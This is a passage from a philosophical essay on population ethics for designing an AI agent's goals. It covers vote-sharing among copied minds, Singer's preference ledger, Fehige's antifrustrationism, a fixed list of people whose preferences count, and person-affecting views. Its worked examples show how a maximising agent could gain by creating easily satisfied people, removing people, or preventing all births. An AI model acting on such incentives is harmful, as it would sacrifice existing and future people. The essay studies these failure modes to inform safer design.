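This can be unfair to copies that develop lives of their own. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, an AI called Shriya duplicates herself, and one Shriya works as a scientist while the other stays at home with their baby. After twenty years they may be very different people, but each would still have only half a vote. Someone could also steal a copy of a person, alter its values and duplicate it a thousand times. If these copies share the victim's vote, the thief controls nearly all of it. Designers could instead take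 the copies' votes out of the share of whoever made them, if they could identify that person.

Making copies share a vote wouldn't stop someone from designing a million new minds that support the same cause without copying any voter. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce such minds, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate their creation. There is also no sharp boundary between a copy and a new person. Schwitzgebel observes that an AI parent could duplicate itself and add more and more variation until the result was closer to an ordinary child. Human parents don't lose part of their vote when they have a child, so a vote-sharing rule would need a threshold for how much variation makes someone a new voter.

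### What counts as one person

All these repairs require a way to count people. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or another instance of the same one. If people matter because of their experiences, there is a case for counting every running copy. They hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. But they also accept that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if those copies have the same moral status as anyone else. So a copy's suffering can matter fully even if the copy has no separate vote.

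The choice of reference time can skew the count even when nobody is trying to game it. One of Dai's readers imagined a scientist who splits into trillions of branches, tests a different hypothesis in each, and merges them when one finds the answer. If the reference time falls after the split but before the merge, the scientist may outweigh the rest of humanity. Counting people a day earlier or later would give a completely different result.

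Merging also lets people gain by splitting only briefly. If three people are about to divide a pie equally, one of them can split in two, receive two quarters and merge again with half the pie.

In *Strange Intelligence*, the draft paper that Robo-Elon comes from, Schwitzgebel calls beings that can divide and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters". He presents them as a counterpart to Nozick's utility monsters, which are a problem for theories that add up benefits. Fission-fusion monsters are a problem for theories of individual rights, because those theories need stable persons whom we can count. Hibbard's 0-to-1 scale protects against utility monsters but not against beings that multiply.

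Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) reach a similar conclusion about democracy in *Artificial Persons*. They argue that AI systems could in principle be persons if they had a sense of justice and a conception of the good, although they don't think current systems qualify. "One person, one vote" assumes that persons are discrete and easy to count. They see no clear answer to how many persons a system contains, or how many votes it should have, if it can copy itself and merge with its copies. They don't take this as a reason to deny that it is a person. They think political philosophy needs new principles for a society with such different kinds of people.

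Existing AI systems raise a version of the counting problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers whether seventeen instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, so instances that share a bundle would count as one agent. By this test, Dr. Evil's copies would probably be one agent too, because a single different experience would hardly change what they believe and want. The test is hard to apply, however, because we usually have to infer an AI's goals from its behaviour, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Someone who wanted extra votes could also train copies to appear different.

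*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes the alternative of measuring total computation. This avoids having to say where one individual ends and another begins, but the resulting number is hard to interpret. An agent could learn from it how much computing was happening, but not whose values to consult.

The fixed list has an advantage here if the agent also uses value anchoring. A member who later splits into a thousand people still has one place on the list, and two members who merge still have two. Designers therefore have to decide only once what counts as one person. If they choose a date before anyone can copy a mind, every member will be an ordinary human and counting them will be easy. A moving-date rule would require a new decision at every update, perhaps after splitting and merging have become common.

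A date that early leaves out every digital person, including those whom nobody created to win votes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an AI called Emma, whose mind is similar to an ordinary adult's. She has to follow society's rules but has no say in them, which the paper calls "wrongful disenfranchisement". But according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), some rights could make an AI takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. An early list reduces that risk by leaving Emma's interests to the goodwill of the humans on it.

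## Whether satisfying a preference one has created is a gain

A fixed list excludes the satisfaction of people the agent creates, except where existing people care about it. So far we have treated this as a way to remove a dangerous incentive. But someone who holds the total view could object that the ten new people in option B really are satisfied, so the list leaves out something good. The objection succeeds only if creating a preference and then satisfying it makes things better.

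### A harmless addiction

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, tests this within a single life. Someone who wants to improve your life proposes to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if you can't satisfy it within an hour. You always can, because you will have an ample supply. The injections bring no pleasure either, and your days will otherwise be as they are now.

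Parfit calls a theory of wellbeing summative if it gives each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled one a negative number, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and adds them up. Suppose someone injects you with an addictive drug against your will. Your wish not to be an addict counts for −50, and each morning's fulfilled desire for another injection counts for +10. Your total is positive by the sixth morning and reaches 3,600 after a year, so on this view the person who injected you has done you a favour. Parfit finds this implausible, and few people would agree to be addicted on these terms.

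Parfit shows that the sum can't be repaired by ignoring every desire a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain strongly wants it to stop, and would prefer not to have that desire, because without it they would not be in pain. If the desire didn't count, great pain would not be bad for anyone.

His own solution is to count only global preferences, which are about your whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become addicted, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. The morning cravings don't count separately, because you already took them into account when you formed your global preference.

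The difference also matters for long lives. Parfit compares fifty years of extremely high quality with an indefinite number of years that are barely worth living. If an excellent day adds 100 to the sum and a drab one adds 1, then 5,000 drab years equal the fifty excellent ones, and any longer drab life has a higher total. Parfit thinks he would globally prefer the fifty years, whichever life he had. Summing within one life has the same weakness as summing across people, because enough small gains can outweigh anything.

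A drug that also changed how you felt about being an addict would cause trouble for the global view too. Parfit considers someone who would be glad of whichever evening they chose, a party or staying in with *King Lear*, and says the better evening is the one they would be much gladder of. If the drug made you passionately glad to be an addict, the same test would favour the addiction. Value anchoring avoids this by using only the preferences you had before the injection. But when an agent creates somebody new, there are no earlier preferences to use. The agent could make people who crave the drug every morning and approve of their lives as a whole.

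### Preferences as debts

Peter Singer's answer covers new people as well as new desires. It comes from a debate about whether killing an animal is acceptable if an equally happy one takes its place. In *Taking Life* (National Humanities Center, 2011), Singer notes that if creating happy life is good, then presumably the planet should hold as many happy beings as it can. On that view, unless there is some reason to prefer happy people, we should eliminate almost all humans to make room for a much larger number of small, happy animals such as mice, which is a version of option C.

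Singer thought that animals without self-awareness might be replaceable, but that persons were not, because they have preferences about their own future. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1980 that preference utilitarianism does not support this exception. If satisfying preferences is what matters, a new person's satisfied preferences should make up for those that a killing frustrates. Singer replied that creating a preference is like entering a debit in a moral ledger, and that satisfying it only cancels the debit, so there is no net gain.

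Suppose Ann's preferences about her future have a total strength of 50. An agent kills her and creates Zoe, whose preferences also have a total strength of 50 and are all satisfied. On a summative view, Zoe's +50 cancels Ann's −50. On the ledger view, satisfying Zoe's preferences only cancels the debit from creating them, so her entry is 0 and Ann's −50 remains.

| State of a preference of strength 1 | Summative score | Ledger score |
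|---|---|---|
| Exists and is satisfied | +1 | 0 |
| Exists and is frustrated | −1 | −1 |
| Never exists | 0 | 0 |

A reader of the philosopher Jean Kazez's blog proposed the summative scores as an improvement on Singer's. In *Empty universe*, Kazez (2011) replied that they would make it a good idea to give someone a burning desire for marshmallows and then satisfy it. That act scores 0 on the ledger.

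It also handles both of Parfit's cases without separating wanted desires from unwanted ones. Satisfying the addict's desire for the drug each morning adds nothing, so only the wish not to be an addict counts, and the injection makes things worse. Pain is still bad because the desire to be out of it is unsatisfied. Once someone has been injected, supplying the drug is better than withholding it, because every missed dose frustrates another desire.

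### Fehige's argument

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, turns the same scoring into a theory of how good a world is, which he calls antifrustrationism. He assumes that a world's goodness depends only on which preferences it contains and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. In his best-known example, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. It is hard to see what good we have done. He concludes that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good.

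In a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, Fehige writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." A satisfied preference is better than the same preference frustrated. If it is also exactly as good as no preference, then having no preference is better than having a frustrated one. A new preference can therefore make a world worse, but never better.

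Under a Pareto principle, a change is an improvement if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. To extend the principle to people who might never exist, we need to know whether not existing is worse for them than existing. If antifrustrationism is right, it never is, because someone who never exists has no frustrated preferences. Nobody then loses when an agent decides not to create ten satisfied people.

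*Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a reason for treating satisfied and absent preferences alike. Interests give us reasons to satisfy them, but not to create them. If Kate wants a red tree, we have a reason to paint it red, but before she takes the pill, nobody has a reason to make her want one.

These examples are persuasive partly because the preferences in them are pointless. Someone who learns to love music also acquires preferences and then satisfies them, which looks like a gain. An antifrustrationist can answer that the learner already wanted a richer life, or that the gain lies in the enjoyment. The second answer requires giving up Fehige's assumption that only preferences matter. Fehige and his co-editor Ulla Wessels endorse something close to that assumption in the preface to *Preferences* (1998), the volume containing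 his paper, though they acknowledge that some people consider it unsound and old-fashioned.

Parfit's drug brings no pleasure, so his example tests preference satisfaction alone. If every injection brought great joy, many people would think the injections did the addict some good. The argument against counting created satisfaction is therefore much stronger if utility means preference satisfaction, as it does in Hibbard's design, than if it means pleasure.

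### If every life is a loss

Everyone has some preferences that are never satisfied. In the ledger, every actual life therefore ends in debt, and as far as people's own preferences go, it would have been better if they had never existed. A couple would be doing something bad by having a child they expected to have a wonderful life with a few disappointments, unless the child satisfied enough of other people's preferences. A universe without sentient beings would be better than one full of happy people with a few minor preferences unsatisfied.

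In the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011), Singer compares a universe without sentient life to one whose inhabitants have rich and full lives but some unmet preferences. The debit view ranks the empty universe higher. Singer finds this hard to accept, and sees that ranking the inhabited universe higher seems to require some value that doesn't depend on preferences. McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?* that the debit view is untenable.

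Defenders of the ledger can accept the conclusion but reply that even if a life would have been better not started, it doesn't follow that someone should end it. People who are already alive want to go on living, and many want children and want humanity to survive. Killing them, or preventing them from having children, would frustrate those preferences. This reply works only while those preferences outweigh the frustration that future generations would experience, and with enough future generations they will not.

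Another reply is to let credits offset debits. In an answer to commentators published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer agreed that credits can outweigh debits. He had meant only that creating a new being with an equally good life does not by itself balance the debit of killing someone who has preferences about the future. This narrower claim is enough to answer the replaceability argument, and it allows a good life to come out positive overall. But if the credits come from satisfied preferences, the incentive to create easily satisfied people returns. If each perfectly satisfied new person earned a credit of just 0.01, about 130 new people in option B would make up for neglecting the original two. Under the plain sum, two would be enough, but an agent that can copy software could create 130 almost as easily.

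By 2014, when he published *The Point of View of the Universe* with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, Singer had moved from preference utilitarianism, the theory to which the ledger belonged, to hedonism. Under hedonism, a life with more pleasure than pain counts as good, which removes the objection about unmet preferences. Creating a happy being can therefore be a gain again.

Larock (2009), in *Possible preferences and the harm of existence*, rejects the ledger altogether. According to Antinatalism.info's summary of the thesis, Larock holds that acquiring a new satisfied preference is always good for someone, and that missing out on one and having a preference frustrated are both harms. The best possible life would be an endless succession of new satisfied preferences, so death is an infinite harm because it cuts the succession short. This view explains why learning to love music is good, but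 it would also make Parfit's injections good. It also makes it hard to explain why dying at 20 is worse than dying at 90, since both would be infinitely bad.

A more moderate way to soften the objection is to combine the ledger with Parfit's global preferences. Small disappointments would then not count as debts if the person was content with life as a whole. Many good lives would score 0 instead of below 0. Some would still score below 0, because many people who are glad to be alive would have preferred a longer or healthier life.

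### The ledger and the list

The ledger changes how preferences score, and the fixed list changes whose preferences score. To compare them, we can put the ledger on Hibbard's scale. If a utility of 1 means that all of a person's preferences are satisfied, then 1 − u_i(h) measures how far person i falls short. Adding up the shortfalls of all N people who ever exist in history h gives

Ledger score = −(the sum of 1 − u_i(h)) = (the sum of u_i(h)) − N.

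The ledger subtracts 1 for each person who exists, and each person can add back at most 1. The ledger and the ordinary sum can rank histories differently only when the agent's acts affect who exists. The same is true of the sum and the average.

The table applies the ordinary sum, the ledger and a fixed list to the earlier options, with two people alive at the start. It also includes the child they want and the ten miserable workers on a distant island, on the assumption that the two people neither know nor care about the workers.

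| Option | Utilities | Sum over everyone | Ledger | Sum over the fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: serve the two existing people | 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| B: neglect them and create ten others | 0.2, 0.2, and ten at 1.0 | 10.4 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| C: remove them and create ten others | 0, 0, and ten at 1.0 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| Help them have a child | 0.95, 0.9, and one at 0.6 | 2.45 | −0.55 | 1.85 |
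| Create ten miserable workers | 0.92, 0.83, and ten at 0.1 | 2.75 | −9.25 | 1.75 |

Both remedies rank options B and C below A, no matter how many satisfied people the agent creates. They differ on the last two rows. The fixed list ranks creating the child and creating the workers above option A, because the people on the list are better off. The ledger ranks both below A. The workers' misery counts heavily against creating them, which seems right, but the child's ordinary disappointments also outweigh the parents' gain.

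The fixed list therefore goes further than the arguments of Parfit, Singer and Fehige justify. They give reasons not to reward the agent for satisfying preferences it created, but no reason to ignore preferences it creates and then frustrates. Fehige's argument implies that those frustrated preferences should count, because on his view a frustrated preference is worse than none, whoever has it and whenever they are born.

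The ledger has its own dangerous incentive, though, because it can give the agent a reason to end humanity. Suppose eight billion people each have a utility of 0.9, which would fall to 0.3 if the agent prevented all further births, a total loss of 4.8 billion. If everyone born later would also be at 0.9, each would add a debt of 0.1, so preventing births would be a net gain once it prevented more than 48 billion of them. At the current rate of roughly 130 million births a year, that would take about 370 years. Killing everybody would be a net gain after about 550 years. A fixed list gives the agent no such reason, because the debts of people born later never enter its total.

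The ledger also needs a safeguard against an agent that gets rid of unmet preferences instead of satisfying them. Option C scores −2 only because the two people who were removed still count. If their preferences disappeared from the ledger when they died, option C would score 0, the highest score possible. Deleting an unmet preference from someone who is still alive, as Zinke's preference adjustment machine does, would also raise the score if the deleted preference stopped counting. A designer would have to specify that the unmet preferences people had before they were killed or altered still count, which is close to what value anchoring does for the members of a fixed list.

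The two remedies can also be combined. The agent could add up the utilities of the people on the list and subtract the shortfalls of everyone created later. If shortfalls are measured from 1, creating the child still lowers the total, to 1.85 − 0.4 = 1.45, compared with 1.7 in option A. If they are measured from 0.5, the child has no shortfall and the total stays at 1.85, while the ten workers' shortfalls add up to 4 and bring the total in their case down to −2.25. Satisfied newcomers would still add nothing, so the agent would gain nothing by creating them for their own sake. But the designer would have to decide how bad a life must be before it counts against creating someone. If that decision were based on the preferences of the people on the list, the newcomers' protection would depend on those people.

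## How a fixed list ranks populations

A fixed list gives every history a score, so it ranks even histories that contain different people. This makes it a population axiology, a theory of which populations are better than others. In *Population axiology*, Greaves surveys the leading theories and finds a serious objection to each. We can check whether the same objections apply to the fixed list.

Assume here that members of the list care only about themselves, so u_i(h) measures how good person i's life is in history h. Zero now means a neutral life, whereas on Hibbard's scale it is the lowest possible score.

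### Counting only some people

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, shares this intuition and thinks it shapes much of public policy. For instance, economists who assess road safety count the extra years survivors will live but ignore the survivors' future children and later descendants, whose lives may contain far more wellbeing than those extra years.

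Person-affecting views are attempts to turn the intuition into a theory. Many start from the principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Arrhenius (2009) examines this principle in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* These views usually also hold that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would be worse for that person, but if the person never existed, there would be nobody for it to be worse for. Together, the two claims imply that creating a happy person does not in itself make the world better.

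Three of these views differ over whose wellbeing matters:

- Presentism: only people alive now count.
- Actualism: only people who exist at some time in the actual history count, including those not yet born.
- Necessitarianism: only people who will exist whatever the decision-maker chooses count.

A presentist who adds up wellbeing ranks histories by Dai's U′, while a fixed list ranks them by U″. The fixed list therefore keeps using the presentist ranking from one date, and the two diverge only as people are born and die after that date.

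Greaves reports that presentism seems to have few serious defenders, if any. Fixing the list of people at one date makes it even harder to believe as an account of value. A presentist in 2200 would judge a policy by its effects on people alive then, whereas a list fixed in 2030 would rank policies in 2200 by how well they serve people who are already dead.

The fixed list is also close to necessitarianism, which counts only the people who will exist whatever the agent does. Everyone on the list is already alive at the reference time, so necessitarianism counts them too. It also counts a baby due a week later, who will almost certainly exist but is not on the list. Still, the two views nearly coincide at the agent's first decision, because its choices will soon change who is born, and few people born in later decades would exist regardless.

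### Five cases

Suppose Ann and Ben are the only people on the list, and each will have a life at level 8 if the agent creates nobody. The agent must choose at the reference time, and it faces one of these cases:

- Adding a happy person. It can create Cleo at 6 without affecting Ann or Ben.
- Adding a miserable person. It can create Cleo at −5, again without affecting them.
- Replacement. It can kill Ann and Ben, which lowers the value of each one's whole life to 3, and create ten people at 10.
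- The Repugnant Conclusion. This is Parfit's name for the claim that for any population, however well off, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. Here the agent can reduce Ann and Ben to 1 and create a thousand others at 1.
- The non-identity problem. It must create one child, either Dora at 3 or Eli at 9. If it creates Dora, she cannot complain that she would have been better off otherwise, because she would not have existed.

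The first four rows of the table compare each change with leaving Ann and Ben at 8. The last row compares creating Eli with creating Dora.

| Case | Total view | Average view | Actualism | Presentism, necessitarianism and the fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a happy person | Better | Worse | Better if she is born, equal if not | Equal |
| Add a miserable person | Worse | Worse | Worse if she is born, equal if not | Equal |
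| Replacement | Better | Better | Better if it happens, worse if not | Worse |
| Repugnant Conclusion | Better | Worse | Better if it happens, worse if not | Worse |
| Eli instead of Dora | Better | Better | Better if Eli is born, worse if Dora is | Equal |

The fixed list rejects replacement and the large, drab population because Ann and Ben would lose under either. But on the total view, a thousand people with a utility of 1 each easily make up for the 14 units Ann and Ben lose.

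The average view also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but Greaves describes another problem with it. Adding one person at −1 to Ann and Ben lowers the average from 8 to 5, while adding ten people at 3 lowers it to about 3.8. The average view therefore ranks creating one person whose life is not worth living above creating ten people whose lives are worth living. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. The fixed list ranks the two additions equally.

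Actualism would be useless to an agent in the last three cases, because whatever the agent did would turn out to be the better choice. If it creates Dora, only her wellbeing counts, because she is actual and Eli is not, and the reverse holds if it creates Eli. Greaves objects that whether one outcome is better than another should not depend on which one happens.

Necessitarianism has a different flaw, which is that adding an option can change how it ranks the existing ones. If the agent must create Cleo with a utility of either 6 or 2, she will exist whatever it does, so she counts and 6 is better. If the agent may also create nobody, her existence depends on its choice, so she no longer counts and 6 and 2 are equally good. The fixed list avoids both flaws, because neither the agent's choice nor its range of options affects who is on the list. But it treats 6 and 2 as equally good in both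 situations.

The fixed list also rejects the Repugnant Conclusion in fewer cases than the table suggests. If both populations consisted entirely of people not yet born, and Ann and Ben were equally well off either way, the list would rank the population with excellent lives equal to the one with drab lives.

### When members care about other people

Real people are less selfish than Ann and Ben. If the people on the fixed list would hate to see anyone created in misery, adding Cleo at −5 lowers their scores, so the list ranks adding her as worse. If they would rather see Eli born than Dora, the list ranks creating Eli as better.

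Some forms of altruism would bring back the conclusions that the list avoids. Let w_i(h) be person i's own wellbeing, and suppose each of the n members gives everyone else's wellbeing a small weight a:

u_i(h) = w_i(h) + a × (the total wellbeing of everyone else in h)

When the agent adds up the members' utilities, it counts each member's wellbeing 1 + (n − 1)a times, once from the member and the rest from the other members. It counts each outsider's wellbeing na times. The weight of an outsider relative to a member is therefore

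t = na / (1 + (n − 1)a).

If Ann and Ben each care a tenth as much about anyone else as about themselves, t is about 0.18. A thousand people at wellbeing 1 then contribute as much as 182 units of the members' own wellbeing, so the fixed list ranks the large, drab population higher. With eight billion members, t would still be 0.89 if each gave a stranger a billionth of the weight they give themselves. The list would then rank populations almost as the total view does. The agent would again gain by creating satisfied people, this time because the members wanted them.

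Hibbard's scale limits this effect, because no member's rating can rise above 1 however many people the agent creates. Many altruistic people also share Narveson's view, caring how well later people live but not how many there are. A fixed list takes its population ethics entirely from its members, so their view needs to make sense.

### Broome's argument against neutrality

Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, shows how hard it is to state that view consistently. Suppose a couple, each at level 1, are deciding whether to have a child. If adding people is neutral, and neutral means exactly as good as adding nobody, then:

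1. Adding the child at level 1 is exactly as good as adding nobody.
2. Adding the same child at level 2 is exactly as good as adding nobody.
3. Two things that are each exactly as good as a third are exactly as good as each other, so adding the child at 1 is exactly as good as adding the child at 2.
4. But level 2 is better for the child and worse for nobody, so it is better.

Step 4 contradicts step 3. If we keep step 4, at most one level of wellbeing can be neutral. Adding a person above that level makes the world better, and adding a person below it makes the world worse.

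The fixed list avoids the contradiction by rejecting step 4. If only the couple are on the list and they care only about themselves, all three histories score 2. Broome's step 4 relies on what he calls the principle of personal good: when two histories contain the same people, and one is better for some of them and worse for none, it is better. The fixed list follows this principle for its members but not for anyone else.

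Members who share Narveson's intuition face the contradiction themselves. A parent may think it doesn't matter whether the couple have the child, but that if they do, level 2 is better than level 1. This view is reasonable, and Broome thinks most people hold it, but no utility function can express it. The parent would have to give both histories with the child the same number as the history without the child, and also give one a higher number than the other. Hibbard's agent asks simulated people for a number, so it would force them to misreport this view.

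One can also defend neutrality by saying that a world with the extra person and a world without her are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between caring for his mother and joining the Free French forces. Perhaps neither choice was better, but slightly improving one would not have settled the matter, as it would have if the choices were equally good.

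Broome argues in 2005 that this version of neutrality is "greedy". We can illustrate his point with three histories:

| History | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Sum over everyone | Sum over Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | does not exist | 16 | 16 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 16 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 | 15 |

If adding Cleo is neutral, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, since it contains the same people with more wellbeing, shared more equally. So C is not worse than A. But moving from A to C harms Ben and makes a supposedly neutral addition, so we would expect C to be worse than A, yet the addition has cancelled the harm to Ben.

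The result is hard to accept on a large scale. Climate change will kill many people and change how many are ever born. If changes in population are neutral in the greedy sense, they could cancel the badness of the deaths, leaving climate change neutral overall. Broome finds this absurd and gives up the intuition of neutrality as a claim about goodness. Rabinowicz (2009) replies in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality* that greediness is an acceptable feature of neutrality. He explains incommensurability by saying that more than one ordering of the options is permissible. But an agent that maximises a single score cannot treat two histories as incommensurable, because their scores always make one better than the other or both equally good. A designer would need a further rule for choosing between such histories.

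Neutrality is not greedy with a fixed list. C scores 15 and A scores 16, so the harm to Ben makes C worse than A, as Broome thinks it should. However, the list also ranks C below B, so the agent will not take 1 from Ben to give Cleo 3, even though she exists in both.

### What the indifference costs

Arrhenius describes a choice between two futures that are equally good for everyone now alive. In one, all later people have excellent lives, and in the other, a different group of the same size has hellish ones. If the people on a fixed list are selfish, the list ranks the two futures equally, as presentism does. Greaves calls that verdict "obviously absurd".

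Exact ties are rare, because something will usually make one future slightly better for the members. If the hellish future raised Ann's wellbeing by 0.001, a maximising agent would choose it. It would also refuse to make the members slightly worse off, even to prevent any number of awful lives. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses a similar case to explain why many people reject views that give no weight to later people's suffering.

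The agent may also create someone purely for the members' benefit and then treat that person badly. Broome gives a version of a case from Parfit in which two parents with one child are considering a second:

| Option | Each parent | First child | Second child | Sum over existing people | Sum over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second child, unequal shares | 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| No second child | 4 | 5 | does not exist | 13 | 13 |
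| Second child, equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

If the list contains the parents and the first child, the agent chooses unequal shares. It creates the second child because this helps the first, and it has no reason to share more equally afterwards.

The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a procedure that would prevent this. For each group of people who might exist, the decision-makers first find the option that is best for that group. They then choose among these options, giving full weight to their own interests and a reduced weight t to those of outsiders. In the first stage, equal shares beat unequal shares by 16 to 15. In the second stage, having no second child scores 13 and equal shares score 12 + 4t, so the parents stop at one child if t is less than a quarter.

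An agent could combine this procedure with a fixed list by setting t to 0. It would still gain nothing from newcomers' satisfaction, but it could no longer create people to exploit them. It would create someone only if the members would benefit even after that person received fair treatment.

Broome likes many of the results but doubts that Dasgupta has justified the procedure. If the interests of the larger family should govern how its members share, it is unclear why those interests should not count when the parents decide whether to have another child. The results also depend on who would exist. If the child who received an unequal share would be a different person from the one who received an equal share, the two options would not be compared in the first stage, so the unequal option would survive and win in the second. Grouping histories by the number of people would fix this, but Dasgupta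 bases his justification on the special claims that members of a community have on one another, and people do not form a community just because their populations are the same size.

### Replies from defenders

Defenders of person-affecting views have several answers to these objections, and each has different implications for a fixed list.

Some philosophers accept the verdict on Dora and Eli. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley calls views that permit creating the worse-off child "narrow" and notes that a growing number of philosophers hold them. One is David Boonin, who argues that either choice is permissible as long as both lives are worth living. In *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, Risberg replies that Boonin's argument would also make it permissible to create someone whose life is not worth living instead of someone whose life is. The fixed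 list has this implication too, since it would rank creating Dora equal to creating Eli even if Dora were at −5.

Thornley gives narrow views a harder case by adding a third option:

- Create Amy at 1.
- Create Bobby at 100.
- Create both at 10.

Permitting the first option is implausible because the third is better for Amy and also gives Bobby a good life. Permitting the third is implausible because it takes 90 units from Bobby to create Amy with a mediocre life. If only the second is permissible, adding the third option makes the first wrong, even though the third is itself wrong. Neither Amy nor Bobby is on the fixed list, so all three options tie. The list therefore avoids this odd dependence on extra options, but it implausibly permits both the first and the third.

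Other defenders hold "wide" views, which require creating the better-off child. One way to do this is to treat Dora and Eli as counterparts, as if they were the same person at two possible levels. A designer could build such a comparison into the agent. But Thornley's objection to wide views matters for any agent that acts step by step. Suppose the agent first decides whether to create Amy at 1, and later decides whether to create Bobby at 100. Creating Amy but not Bobby would be wrong as a single act, so a wide view must say one of three things about the two-step version:

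- The agent may do in two steps what it may not do in one.
- It is wrong to create Amy in the first place, although her life would be good and Bobby could still follow.
- The agent must create Bobby if it has already created Amy, but not otherwise, although her existence makes no difference to him.

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, gives an account on which the suffering a life would contain gives us a reason that can require us not to create it. The happiness it would contain gives us only a permitting reason, which can make creating the life acceptable but never obligatory. This explains why it is wrong to create a miserable person but not wrong to leave a happy one uncreated. It also allows people to have children whose good lives will include some suffering.

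Pummer applies this to a climate policy that would be slightly worse for each of the eight billion people now alive but much better for the trillions who live two centuries from now. The policy would also change who those trillions are, so nobody born without it could say they would have been better off with it. Pummer argues that we can still be required to adopt such a policy, because it would lead to lives with less suffering. An agent using a fixed list with selfish members would reject the policy. To follow Pummer, the agent would need a reason to avoid later people's suffering that did not depend on the list's members. His argument helps less when two groups of later people would suffer equally and differ only in happiness.

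Arrhenius defends a compromise that counts everyone's wellbeing but subtracts something when people are worse off than they could have been. Suppose one medical programme would cure a thousand children already conceived, and another would lead women to delay conception so that a thousand different, healthy children were born instead. The total view ranks the programmes equally, but Arrhenius's compromise favours the cure, because without it particular children would be worse off. The compromise also ranks the blissful future above the hellish one, but because it does this by counting the wellbeing of people who might be created, an agent that maximised this score would again gain by creating satisfied people.

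A more general reply is that every other theory also has serious flaws. Several philosophers have proved impossibility theorems, which show that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain short lists of attractive conditions, such as avoiding both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions without Dropping Standard Axioms in Population Economics* (2025) reports similar results for more natural versions of the conclusions to be avoided, and concludes that some compromise is necessary. Greaves notes that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is enough to escape all the theorems she surveys, and some philosophers now accept it. The theorems weaken the case for rejecting a view because it has one bad implication, but indifference between bliss and hell is an unusually bad one.

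### A rule for an agent

Broome ends his 2005 paper by suggesting that neutrality might survive as a view about responsibility. A couple may be able to make the world better by having a child who would have a good life, but they do nothing wrong if they decide not to. Pummer likewise presents his view as one about which acts are permissible, and makes no claim about which outcomes are best. Someone could therefore reject the fixed list as an account of value and still want an agent to follow it.

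Even a supporter of the total view might have reason to want a fixed list. An agent that maximises total wellbeing needs a definition of wellbeing, and a small error in that definition could lead the agent to fill the universe with beings that score well but don't have lives worth living. With a fixed list, existing people judge that future by their own values and can give it a low score. If the total view is correct, they can also come to accept it and ask the agent to create more happy people.

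A fixed list also protects existing people from extreme demands. In one of Thornley's examples, humanity could survive for a billion years and a hundred quadrillion people could have wonderful lives. The total view would require everyone now alive to accept a life barely worth living in order to raise the chance of that future by less than one in a million. An agent with a fixed list would impose this sacrifice only if the people on it were altruistic enough to want it.

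Those who think creating happy people is good will see the same feature as a potential disaster. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) suggests in *It's Good To Create Happy People* that the future could contain 10^52 people or more. An agent with a fixed list might forgo nearly all the good lives there could ever be, whereas a couple who decide against having a child forgo one. Broome raises the possibility that we have no responsibility for population size, even on the scale of climate change, but he doesn't argue for it.

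An agent that maximises the members' utilities also lacks the couple's freedom to decide whether to have the child and to take its interests into account. If the members are selfish, the agent must harm later people whenever this benefits the members even slightly. No ordinary view of parental responsibility allows that, since parents may decline to have a child but may not create a miserable one for their own convenience.

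Calling the fixed list a rule of action therefore answers the complaint that it leaves out the value of happy lives, but not the complaint that it permits hellish ones. To answer the second complaint, its defenders have to either show that the people on the list would care enough about later people to prevent such lives, or add a separate penalty for bad lives.

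## What a fixed list does for people born later

Under a fixed list, people born after the reference time count only to the extent that the members consider them in their ratings. Whether this is enough to prevent hellish lives depends on how much the members care about later people and what they care about.

### A tenth of the weight

Suppose each member rates a history by the formula

u_i(h) = 0.9 × w_i(h) + 0.1 × F(h),

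where w_i(h) is how well the member's own life goes and F(h) is how well later people live on average, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over the members gives

score = 0.9 × (the members' average wellbeing) + 0.1 × F(h).

The number of later people does not appear in this formula, so their wellbeing gets 10% of the weight whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. The table assumes eight billion members and compares the result with a rule that counts members and later people equally.

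| Number of later people | Their share if each member gives them 10% | Their share if everyone counts equally | Weight of one later person compared with one member, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.00001% | about 890,000 times as much |
| 890 million | 10% | 10% | the same |
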